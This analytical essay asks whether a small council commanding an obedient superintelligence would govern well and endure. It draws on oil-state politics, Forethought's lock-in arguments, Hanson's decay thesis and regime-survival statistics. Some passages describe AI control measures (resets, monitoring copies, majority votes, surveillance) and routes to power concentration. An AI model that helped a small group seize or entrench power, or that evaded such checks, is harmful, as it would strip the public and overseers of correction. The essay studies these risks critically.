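Oil states come closest to having a ruler with money and little need for people. Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, used the term "rentier state" for a country that regularly receives large payments from abroad for a resource. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in the 1980s. A government that sells oil can hand out money instead of collecting it, and people who pay no taxes have less leverage to demand a say in government spending. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Low taxes, patronage and heavy spending on security forces seemed to be part of the reason.

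Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Countries differ in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without it. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross split the same data by period in 2014. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of it in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found that oil has made it harder for countries to become democratic since then.

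If Andersen and Ross are right, the key factor is whether the ruler controls the income. The council would control its superintelligence directly, so it would resemble an oil state after nationalisation more than one before it. But the evidence is disputed and covers only a few decades of the most relevant period.

Oil income also leaves rulers a lot of choice about whether to spend it on the public. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine summarize Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each had one autocrat for decades. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman built public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the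 money, infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand to 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers had reason to fear their subjects, so they bought them off with hospitals and schools. Norway did well because it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In both countries, the people had some power over the government when the money arrived. A council that controls every weapon would have less to fear from its subjects than Oman's sultan did, so Norway is the more useful model. Its example suggests that the founders should build strong institutions before the superintelligence exists.

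### From oil to artificial intelligence

Drago and Laine think AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. They call this the intelligence curse. Like Olson's settled bandit, a state has a reason to pay for schools and roads while it can tax its people's work, and it loses that reason if machines do the work. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies in a similar way.

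Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ports, ministries and army. Its oil will also run out one day, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Neither restraint would apply to AI. Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt would win lasting concessions, as it did in Oman, because a regime can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed, and cheap drones and surveillance would make revolts easier to defeat.

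Governments need more from citizens than taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections are the visible way people keep a state working for them, but that the state's need for their labour and cooperation may matter more. Soldiers and police can stand aside while others overthrow the government, and judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. As AI takes over these jobs, states lose practical reasons to treat people well. People might still vote while AI systems draft the laws, and the laws might become too complicated to challenge without another AI.

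In their account, nobody needs to plot. A state that keeps human soldiers and clerks falls behind rivals that automate, so even well-meaning governments are under pressure to do the same. If the council governed the whole world, it would have no such rivals and could keep human judges and police officers as a safeguard. It might not want to, because human staff sometimes refuse orders.

Carvalho considers how much rich people depend on others. A feudal lord treated his peasants harshly, but he needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and people to grow his food, and custom gave him obligations to them. A family that owns a car factory today must hire workers, find buyers and pay taxes at several stages. If the family could convert the factory to make robots, and the robots could grow its food and build its houses, it would need neither workers nor buyers, and the government would have no sales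 or wages to tax. Carvalho expects such families to stop feeling that they belong to the same society as everyone else. The council's households would be in this position from the start.

These arguments assume that elites share power mainly when they gain from it. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) offers historical support for this in its review of why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. Governments needed mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain. Growing equality also made democracy less frightening to the rich, because the poor had less reason to vote for heavy redistribution. Automation threatens all three of these reasons for sharing power.

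Researchers disagree about how much fear of revolution contributed to democratization. Carvalho follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up power to prevent unrest. Von Knebel thinks this was probably not the main reason, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic. In either case, the pressures that once forced reform would be weaker for the council, because obedient machines would protect it from riots and replace its soldiers and workers.

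It is less clear that elites would take back concessions they have already made. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is too recent, and its history too complicated, to support firm generalisations. He also thinks that rulers might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such popular autocracies could be the most stable kind.

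### When public goods become cheap

Selectorate theory suggests one reason for hope. In the version from the University of Chicago, each citizen gets one unit of benefit from a public good, and the ruler provides it if its price is below W, the number of essential supporters. A ruler with five essential supporters will therefore provide a good worth a million units in total to a million people only if it costs less than five units. At today's prices, that rules out most hospitals and schools. But a superintelligence could make many things so much cheaper that some might fall below that price.

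The council would also provide things its members could not enjoy alone. For example, it would want to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid, because councillors would die along with everyone else. The public would be in more danger where members had private substitutes for public services. Members would have no selfish reason to run village clinics if the best doctors, human or artificial, already looked after them at home.

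A ruler who needs no supporters may still be kind. In the model, she can use whatever she does not spend on supporters as she likes, and she might choose to spend it on the poor. If a comfortable life for everybody cost one part in ten thousand of her revenue, a faint sense of duty could be enough for her to provide it. This is a serious objection to the bleakest predictions of Drago and Laine, which rest on the assumption that incentives are nearly decisive. But people who lived on such generosity would depend on every later ruler feeling the same duty, which is unlikely over several centuries.

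### Competition and false alarms

The comparison with oil assumes that AI will produce large profits for whoever controls it, but competition could erode those profits. In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, Carvalho thought it had become more likely that advanced AI would be inexpensive to build and run anywhere. Companies would then find it hard to charge much for it, and every country could have its own. He added that the profits might move to firms that sell applications, and that governments might restrict the technology for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competition.

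Cheap AI would shrink the income that a government could collect from a few companies, but it would not make workers necessary again, so Carvalho treats the broken dependence between classes as a danger even if nobody monopolises AI. Competition would matter more to the council as a source of rivals. Other groups with their own superintelligence could resist the council's orders or offer people somewhere else to go, and the council would then have to care what people wanted. It might therefore try to prevent anyone else from building one.

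Another objection is that automated repression makes too many mistakes to replace the consent of the governed. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone it flags, they anger thousands of people who had been loyal, but if they raise the threshold for suspicion, they miss real opponents.

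China's pandemic health codes caused anger of this kind. The system sent people into quarantine without explanation, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Mass demonstrations followed later that year, and the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. In Iran, cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not prevent the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias.

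Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the problem, because dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials feed the system false data to please their superiors. Their argument is convincing for present-day autocracies but less so for the council. The figure of 10,000 depends on the error rate, which can fall. A superintelligence could also investigate every person on the list. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 100 innocent people on it if its errors were independent of the first check's, and a third would leave about one. In practice the errors would overlap, since a chemistry teacher who reads banned newspapers may look suspicious every time. Still, the council would no longer be limited by a shortage of human investigators or misled by ambitious local officials.

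False alarms also hurt a ruler mainly because the people they anger can retaliate. Iran's government needed thousands of men who were willing to shoot. A council with reliable autonomous weapons would need none, and it might not care how many innocent people it angered. Errors that were disastrous for the public would then be only a minor problem for the council.

### Nine people who need one another

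If the superintelligence replaced every soldier, clerk and taxpayer, the councillors would still need one another's votes, and only they could form a winning coalition. Suppose they elect an outside chair, who controls the spending and needs five of the nine votes to stay in office. With the numbers used earlier, she pays five councillors 4 each, gives the other four nothing and keeps 80. This calculation works only for coalitions of up to five councillors. If the charter required seven votes, the chair would need only enough supporters to block a rival, and the model would behave differently.

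If the chair may instead fill the seats from a pool of 500 qualified people, each councillor becomes easy to replace, and the bill falls by about half. The model predicts that councillors will want a small pool and the chair a large one. Under the model, opening the seats to more candidates could also make the council more obedient to whoever controls appointments, even though it sounds democratic. The public would gain only if the number of people whose support the chair needed also grew.

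Without a chair, the nine would have trouble agreeing on how to divide the revenue. If five of them shared it equally, each would get 20. The excluded four could offer one of the five 40 and take 15 each, and all five members of the new majority would be better off. The four councillors left out of that majority could then break it up in the same way. Councillors who foresaw this would look for ways to bind themselves to an agreement, perhaps through kinship, a shared ideology or strict rules about who gets what.

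*Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* assumes that all dictators want to stay in office and take as much as they can, and it uses power sharing to explain why party autocracies are more stable than military ones. A nine-member council that commanded a superintelligence, with a charter and a fixed number of votes, would resemble a ruling party more than a group of generals. That should help it last, but stable power sharing among its members would not protect anyone else.

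Rulers may even repress outsiders to keep the peace with insiders. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, studied autocrats who opened up their economies, which threatened the officials and officers around them. Where these insiders were strong, rulers often compensated them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for instance, turned on opponents they had long tolerated. Similarly, a councillor with a political base at home might demand, say, the arrest of her rivals in return for her vote.

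Kaire also notes that a new industry can give a leader new allies. He suspects that China's AI sector is producing business leaders who owe their success to Xi Jinping, which could free Xi from depending on older elites. A councillor's strength would likewise depend on what she had besides her seat. The others would have to bargain with her if she also led a country with its own army and AI systems, but if she had only her seat, she would lose all her power once five colleagues voted her out.

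The founders would have some control over how many supporters the council needed, because a charter can specify whose approval the superintelligence requires before it acts. Rulers normally have no such control over how many soldiers it takes to hold a country. The charter could, for example, require the consent of most of a thousand randomly chosen citizens for any large order. Private favours for so many people would be expensive, so the council would have to offer something of general benefit instead. The rule would be worthless if five councillors could repeal it, so the superintelligence would have to reject any amendment the citizens had not approved.

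## Arguments over whether an obedient superintelligence stops decay

A charter that five councillors cannot repeal needs AI systems that will uphold the same rules for centuries. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that people could build such systems, and that with human-level AI an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that a world government would decay, partly because it would have no competitors.

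### Why past governments did not last

Forethought lists four things that have made governments unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within.

Other countries can bring down a regime by defeating it in war, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. They can also weaken it without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no other countries to defeat it or to make its members lose faith in this way.

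Caplan also thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ageing has a smaller effect, at least on how long dictators rule, since without it the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. In any case, medicine might end ageing, and AI systems need not die.

Technology has changed values by changing how people live and communicate. Farming gathered people into larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. These changes in values would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one group was so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

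Coups usually need soldiers or officials to join in or stand aside, and a ruler with obedient machines would not need either group. An uprising without help from soldiers or officials would fail if the gap in power was large enough. Forethought does not present its list of causes as complete. It argues that past upheavals are weak evidence against future stability, which seems right if AI does remove the causes of those upheavals.

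### Keeping a goal fixed

Computers occasionally corrupt the data they store, so an institution would keep several copies of its goal and use the version that most copies agree on. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Repeating calculations on separate machines works in the same way. This is practical because the redundancy needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one with a million. Keeping copies in distant places protects against fires and earthquakes, which could destroy everything in one building.

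These methods protect data, but an AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and its values might shift as it does, even if every computer works perfectly. Forethought takes this risk seriously because people's values seem to be mixed up with their other knowledge, and the same may be true of AI. Forethought proposes limiting the power of systems that have learned a lot.

For example, the council's superintelligence might run the world's hospitals. For tasks that need no long memory, the council could reset it to a well-tested state every night. For other tasks, less experienced copies could check its decisions and block any that looked catastrophic. Before an especially important decision, the council could start many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and take a majority vote. Voting would remove random drift but not a flaw that all the copies shared.

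Even a fresh copy has to learn about the new situation before judging it, and it may be hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. For example, the council's charter promises to benefit everyone, and the council may have to decide whether that includes AI systems that might be conscious. Forethought would be suspicious of an answer that depended on the order of the arguments, or one that a less informed copy would reject after hearing a fair summary. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider such questions, or even halt philosophy and technological progress to avoid any dilemma that its original goal did not settle.

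Testing is easiest when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, because they can invent situations that it cannot tell from real ones. An institution that kept improving its AI would sometimes have to use weaker systems to test stronger ones. Forethought hopes that many fast testers could outmatch one slightly stronger system, and that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would reveal what the tests missed.

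The institution would also have to defend itself against people who did not share its goal. Its AI systems could do this by watching everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain, so using that much to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years. Forethought doubts that such close surveillance would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

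### Forethought's confidence in its own argument

Forethought considers the arguments about storing goals and resisting attack solid, but is less certain about making AI systems pursue the intended goal and keeping them from drifting. It thinks it more likely than not that an institution could remove almost all internal drift if it wanted to, and it knows of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability. But it cannot show that it has identified every possible cause of drift.

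The paper expresses particular confidence that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, the paper argues that it is more likely than not possible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years. It describes the arguments for this as robust enough to justify a probability of at least 20 percent.

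These estimates describe what people could build if they tried, and Forethought acknowledges that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal they could never change. The case for a dominant institution assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one and let it defend itself. Constantly resetting and testing AI systems could be a terrible wrong if they are conscious. It would also block changes that come from careful reflection, though Forethought hopes most institutions would welcome such changes.

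### Lock-in escape velocity

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and make every police and military machine obey that constitution. The government could also reload the original AI to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

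Rulers would not need all this at the start. If they could probably hold power for ten years, they could use that time to make another twenty very likely, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to hold power forever.

Even if the periods get longer, the rulers will almost certainly fall eventually unless they also reduce their risk of losing power in each period fast enough. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, they have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to about 10,000 years. If they halve the risk each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. MacAskill explains why they would want to keep reducing the risk, but he does not estimate how fast they could.

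MacAskill restated the idea in a forum post, and a reader, Jacob Watts, objected that it assumes the rulers' motives stay constant. There is a partial answer in MacAskill's earlier essay, which argues that power helps with almost any aim, so rulers who changed their minds would still want to keep it. This is a better reason to expect the council to keep its power than to expect it to keep its purpose, since successive members might all defend the council's monopoly even if each generation used it for something different.

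The post itself, MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), is mostly about a benign version of the same process. A country leading in AI could pause development for a month and use that time to decide whether to extend the pause. A global convention could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. The council's founders could likewise give it a charter that expires unless outsiders renew it. Watts pointed out that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions would also lead gradually to lock-in.

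### Hanson's argument that large systems rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares systems that improve over time with systems that get worse. Biospheres and competitive industries keep accumulating innovations, while organisms die, empires fall, and old software, legal codes and firms tend to become rigid or slow. Hanson asks which group a world government would resemble, and leaves the question open. Because he argues by analogy, it matters whether the causes of decay in his examples would also affect an institution that commands a superintelligence.

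Species may be a better comparison for a digital institution than organisms, since the institution could replace all its worn parts with perfect copies, which an animal cannot do. Hanson suggests that most species adapt to stable surroundings and slowly decline, while the few that have to cope with change stay flexible and outlast them. A council that banned new ideas to keep its AI from drifting might be similarly unprepared for unexpected change.

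The evidence from firms supports Hanson less than it seems to. Older firms grow more slowly, but their death rate does not seem to rise with age, and a council that already governs the world has no need to grow. The evidence from empires is harder to judge. Some, like the Aztec empire, fell to invaders, whom the council would not have to fear. If others fell because their rulers became less capable or more divided, better weapons would not have saved them.

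Hanson's comparison with industries is more worrying for the council. He says innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate an industry, or when regulators everywhere impose the same intrusive rules, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. A world council could have this effect on every subject at once. If it chose a bad way to run schools, no country would be running them differently, so parents might never learn that something better was possible. A superintelligence could design a trial of ten kinds of school, but the council would have to order the trial and accept the results, even if they embarrassed some members.

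In Caplan's account, the sight of richer foreigners made the Soviet system less stable. Forethought counts this among the causes of instability that a world government would remove. Hanson's reasoning implies that removing such comparisons also removes a way to discover that a system is bad. MacAskill partly agrees, since he expects world institutions to last longer because they lack outside pressure to change.

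Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular. One reader replied that a world government should handle planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units. Countries could then run their schools differently and learn from one another. But the council might not allow this for long if comparisons between countries made its own decisions look bad.

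### Rewriting old systems from scratch

In Hanson's software example, programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines haphazardly, and parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Each change then becomes harder to make, so people make fewer. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but Hanson says people almost always end up discarding large systems and writing new ones.

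A superintelligence could make software easy to rewrite. It could trace every dependency, write a replacement overnight, and run the old and new versions side by side to find the differences. If programs rot only because changing them takes so much work, this largely answers Hanson's point about software.

But someone still has to decide what the new system should do. Suppose the council asks for a clean version of its 900 standing orders, and the superintelligence finds that one of them exempts a single port from inspections. The exemption might be a mistake, a favour to someone's relative, or a sensible response to an epidemic that everyone has forgotten. The AI may be able to find out which, but the council has to choose whether to keep the exemption. The port's owners will probably want to keep it, and they may have a friend on the council.

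Legal codes have the same problem. The Roman emperor Justinian had his empire's laws simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result, but both men could overrule people who benefited from the old rules. If blocs with something to lose held five of the council's seats, they could vote down the new code, however little work it took to write. A rewrite could also help insiders capture the council. The secretary who words the council's requests could drop a hundred protections at once, and no member could check the whole text without help from the AI.

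The council's superintelligence has instructions to obey the council. A fixed goal of serving the founders' purpose would settle many of these questions, because the superintelligence could then delete, without a vote, every order that did not serve that purpose.

### Stable against everything except the commanders

The permanence argument is strongest when the founders give AI systems a goal that no later human can change. Forethought also describes an institution whose values depend on certain people's decisions and which would be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". The council of nine is this kind of institution, because any five living members can tell the superintelligence what to do.

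This changes what it means to remove each of the four sources of instability.

| Source of instability | If AI systems hold a fixed goal | If nine people give the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | No outsider can overturn the goal | No outsider can correct the council |
| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age | New members bring new aims, or old members never leave |
| New technology and values | Fresh copies of the AI apply the original goal | Members can change their values and order the AI to follow |
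| Internal rebellion | Loyal machines protect the goal | Loyal machines protect any five members who agree |

Suppose again that five members order the superintelligence to give their friends the treatment for ageing first. The safeguards would not prevent this, even if they all worked as designed. Error correction would preserve the order exactly. A reset would return the superintelligence to a state in which it obeyed any five members, so it would carry out the order again. Supervising copies would confirm that it was doing what the council intended, and its security machines would stop anyone who tried to seize the medicine.

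Forethought and Hanson could both be right about the same council. Its machinery might run perfectly for a thousand years while its members became corrupt or lost the ability to agree. The dispute depends on who decides what the institution is for. If that purpose is fixed in the AI, the case for permanence is strong. If living people decide it, the methods that keep the AI from drifting don't keep the people from drifting, and they remove some of the outside pressures that used to correct bad rulers.

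Living commanders have an advantage because they can notice a mistake and change course. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect carefully or give up power. But he thinks a dictator would probably reflect less than other people, since nobody could make him defend his views. He also thinks the people most likely to gain such power are more likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. The nine councillors could argue with one another, but that would help only while they disagreed, and a majority that controlled appointments could choose successors who shared its views.

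Founders might combine the two designs by having the superintelligence enforce a few permanent rules, such as limits on members' terms and a ban on orders that favour members, and obey the council on everything else. Forethought thinks it could be good for an institution to change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

Permanent rules would protect the public from a corrupt majority, but they would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The AI would also have to interpret the rules. For example, if the council built a hospital in a city where three members live, the AI would have to judge whether this was a favour to those members or good planning. The founders would have to decide how many such judgements to leave to the AI, and they could not first test their choice over several centuries.

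### A forecast of control by fewer than 25 people

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If that assumption has only an even chance of being true, the probability of reaching this outcome in that way is about half as high.

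Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, which was itself based on more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. By these estimates, more than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because its government could notice the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

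Nobody can check a figure like this against past cases, because no group has ever controlled a superintelligence. Such figures can also be very sensitive to the guesses behind them. If a takeover requires three steps in a row, raising each step's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent raises the takeover's chance from 12.5 to 34 percent. The total of 23 percent is therefore best read as one person's considered opinion. The breakdown by route is probably more useful, because critics can dispute a particular step, such as whether a government would notice what a company was doing in time.

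The council of nine would be small enough to fall within the forecast, even if a treaty had created it and it served everyone faithfully. The 23 percent is the estimated chance that such a small group gains control, so it doesn't depend on whether the group's successors keep to its purpose or abandon it within fifty years.

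## Statistics on how long regimes and institutions last

There are no records of past councils that commanded a superintelligence, but historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of empires, dynasties and other states. Researchers have used those dates to estimate how long a ruling body is likely to last and whether it becomes more fragile with age.

### Steady and rising risk

The hazard rate is the chance that an institution that has lasted to a given age ends within the next year. If one in every hundred states that reach age 150 falls within the next year, the hazard rate at 150 is 1 percent. A state ages, in the statistical sense, if its hazard rate rises as it gets older. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, uses animals to illustrate rising, constant and falling hazard rates. People in rich countries mostly die old. House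 sparrows die at about the same rate throughout their lives. Nearly all clams die very young, but the few that reach maturity face a much lower risk of dying.

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−ht), and the average lifespan is 1/h years. Radioactive atoms decay this way (*Systems Medicine*). In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found the same pattern among 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled. Their average lifespan was about 220 years, so the hazard rate was about 1/220, or 0.45 percent a year.

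If the council of nine faced the same risk, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be e^(−1000/220), or about 1 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a hazard rate of about 0.0105 percent a year. That rate is 43 times lower than the one for Arbesman's empires and implies an average lifespan of about 9,500 years.

The table gives the chance of reaching various ages. It includes an invented institution that ages for two centuries.

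| Hazard rate | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.45% (Arbesman's empires) | 63% | 40% | 26% | 1.1% |
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.8% over 200 years, then constant | 76% | 41% | 18% | 0.07% |
| Constant at 0.0105% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The ageing institution is more likely than Arbesman's empires to survive the early years and about as likely to reach year 200, but it has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of lasting a millennium. So founders who plan for centuries have good reason to ask whether states age.

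### Evidence for and against ageing

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) checked Arbesman's result against 168 empires from the past five thousand years, counting any polity that could enforce its laws and ruled at least one subordinate polity. Their average lifespan was 298 years. The median was 210, close to the 207 expected from a constant hazard rate with that average. In a standard test, the lifespans did not depart significantly from this pattern, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the pattern is right. If the council faced a constant hazard rate with the same average lifespan, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 3.5 percent.

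Harper found that 87 civilisations, listed in 2019 by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, ended at a constant rate of 0.35 percent a year. (At that rate half of them would be gone after about 198 years, not the 82 that Harper gives.) Anders Sandberg also fitted curves to data on civilisations. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, he says that a constant rate fit best, and concludes that civilisations probably collapse through bad luck and not because decadence builds up.

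Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They studied 324 premodern states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and 291 polities from a historical databank called Seshat. In both datasets the hazard rate rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's formation and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes their conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades. The headline is a little misleading, because the risk stops rising at about 200 years instead of becoming overwhelming. Some states have lasted for millennia, whereas very few people live past 100, because the human risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's account of the study.

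Kemp's BBC article on the same research, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), notes that complex systems often recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a breakdown. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and their population recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts just before they collapsed. Europe's first farmers show the same pattern. This supports the idea that resilience fades, but these were whole societies that lived on their harvests, so the pattern may not apply to a governing body.

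### Why the datasets disagree

A state's recorded lifespan depends on what counts as its end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the database that supplied Scheffer's 324 states. An entry can end when a whole society collapses, the state changes its political form, or one ruling group replaces another. Kemp used the dates that experts commonly accept, but he acknowledges that experts often don't define when a state begins or ends. For example, historians can date the end of Byzantium to the sack of Constantinople in 1204 or to the city's final fall in 1453. Scheffer's team handled such disputes by using both early and late estimates.

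For Kemp, Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending. Ciliberti's data list Rome as one long-lived entity but count each Chinese dynasty separately. Splitting long histories into shorter periods leaves few entries that can last a thousand years, and it makes older states look more likely to end than they otherwise would. The BBC reports that the ageing pattern remained when Scheffer's team left out dynasties, so dynasties cannot fully explain it.

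The choice of states also affects the results. Kemp excluded 30 polities because he was unsure they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. They include Venice and the ancient Iranian state of Elam, which are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Ciliberti's shortest-lived entries include the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich, all from after 1800, when Scheffer's data end. Ciliberti's list therefore has more states that ended early and more that lasted very long, and both make ageing harder to detect.

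Ancient states that failed quickly may be missing from every list. A warlord's kingdom that fell apart after eight years might have left no record, and Kemp's criteria exclude states whose authority depended on the ruler's charisma. These gaps would make young states look safer than they were, so the hazard rate would seem to rise afterwards. Sandberg acknowledges this bias in his own work. Harper's results hint at it, because his fitted curve starts at about 107 civilisations although the list has only 87. This would be expected if unusually few civilisations ended early, either because they were sturdy or because historians overlooked the failures. However, missing states could more easily explain a rise over a few decades than one over two centuries.

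The agreement between Scheffer's two datasets, Kemp's and Seshat, is weaker evidence of ageing than it appears, because Kemp used Seshat as a source. But Arbesman's sample of 41 empires is too small to rule out moderate ageing.

A constant average could hide ageing in individual states, because the most fragile ones tend to die first. Suppose half of all states have a hazard rate of 1 percent a year and the other half 0.2 percent, so the average is 0.6 percent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among survivors has fallen to about 0.33 percent, although no state has become safer. If every state were also slowly weakening, the two effects could cancel out, and the data would show no ageing. The same sorting may explain the idea, which *Theories and Models* traces partly to the writer Nassim Taleb, that human ventures become more robust the longer they last.

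Studies of Chinese history have found that the risk of ending can stay constant, rise or fall with age. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. Scheffer's team found that the lifespans of Chinese states had an upper limit of around 300 years, which suggests a rising risk. Kemp mentions a study of 22 dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, in which the risk falls with age. Reigns and dynasties are different things, and 22 dynasties are too few to support a firm conclusion.

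Scheffer's evidence is a good reason to suspect that states become more likely to end as they age, though I would not call it proof. If that risk stays constant or rises, the council would be no safer for having survived its first century.

### Rulers, regimes, constitutions and companies

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ended when a different group takes control under different rules, so a regime can outlast its leader, as the Soviet regime did when Stalin died. About half of the regime changes in the data replaced one autocracy with another.

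Regimes often outlast their leaders. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports on Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when an autocrat left another way, such as in a coup. Rulers who keep power until they die tend to have secure regimes already, so the death itself probably does not make a regime safer.

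Forethought cites Sandberg's estimate that dictators would rule only four years longer without ageing, and the explanation is similar. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes using a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age changes the risk of losing power. The average rule lasted about 12 years. New dictators are in great danger because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they grow old. Most dictators lose power to ambitious people around them, and relatively few die at home in bed, so ending ageing would make little difference.

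Ending ageing would make much more difference to a ruler whom loyal machines protected from rivals. This simplified calculation treats the yearly risks from rivals and from ageing as constant. Rivals remove 1 dictator in 16 each year, which gives an average rule of 16 years without ageing. Ageing removes another 1 in 48, which lowers the average to 12. If machines cut the risk from rivals to a tenth, the average would be about 37 years with ageing and 160 without it. Ending ageing would then add more than a century to the average rule, compared with 4 years without the machines.

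Average tenures are also a poor guide to exceptional rulers. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan thought there was an 80 percent chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. If dictators faced a constant risk of losing power and lasted 16 years on average, a dictator would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to 2018. But Stalin had already destroyed most of his rivals. If even one ageless ruler in fifty could stay in power for centuries, that ruler might matter more than the other forty-nine.

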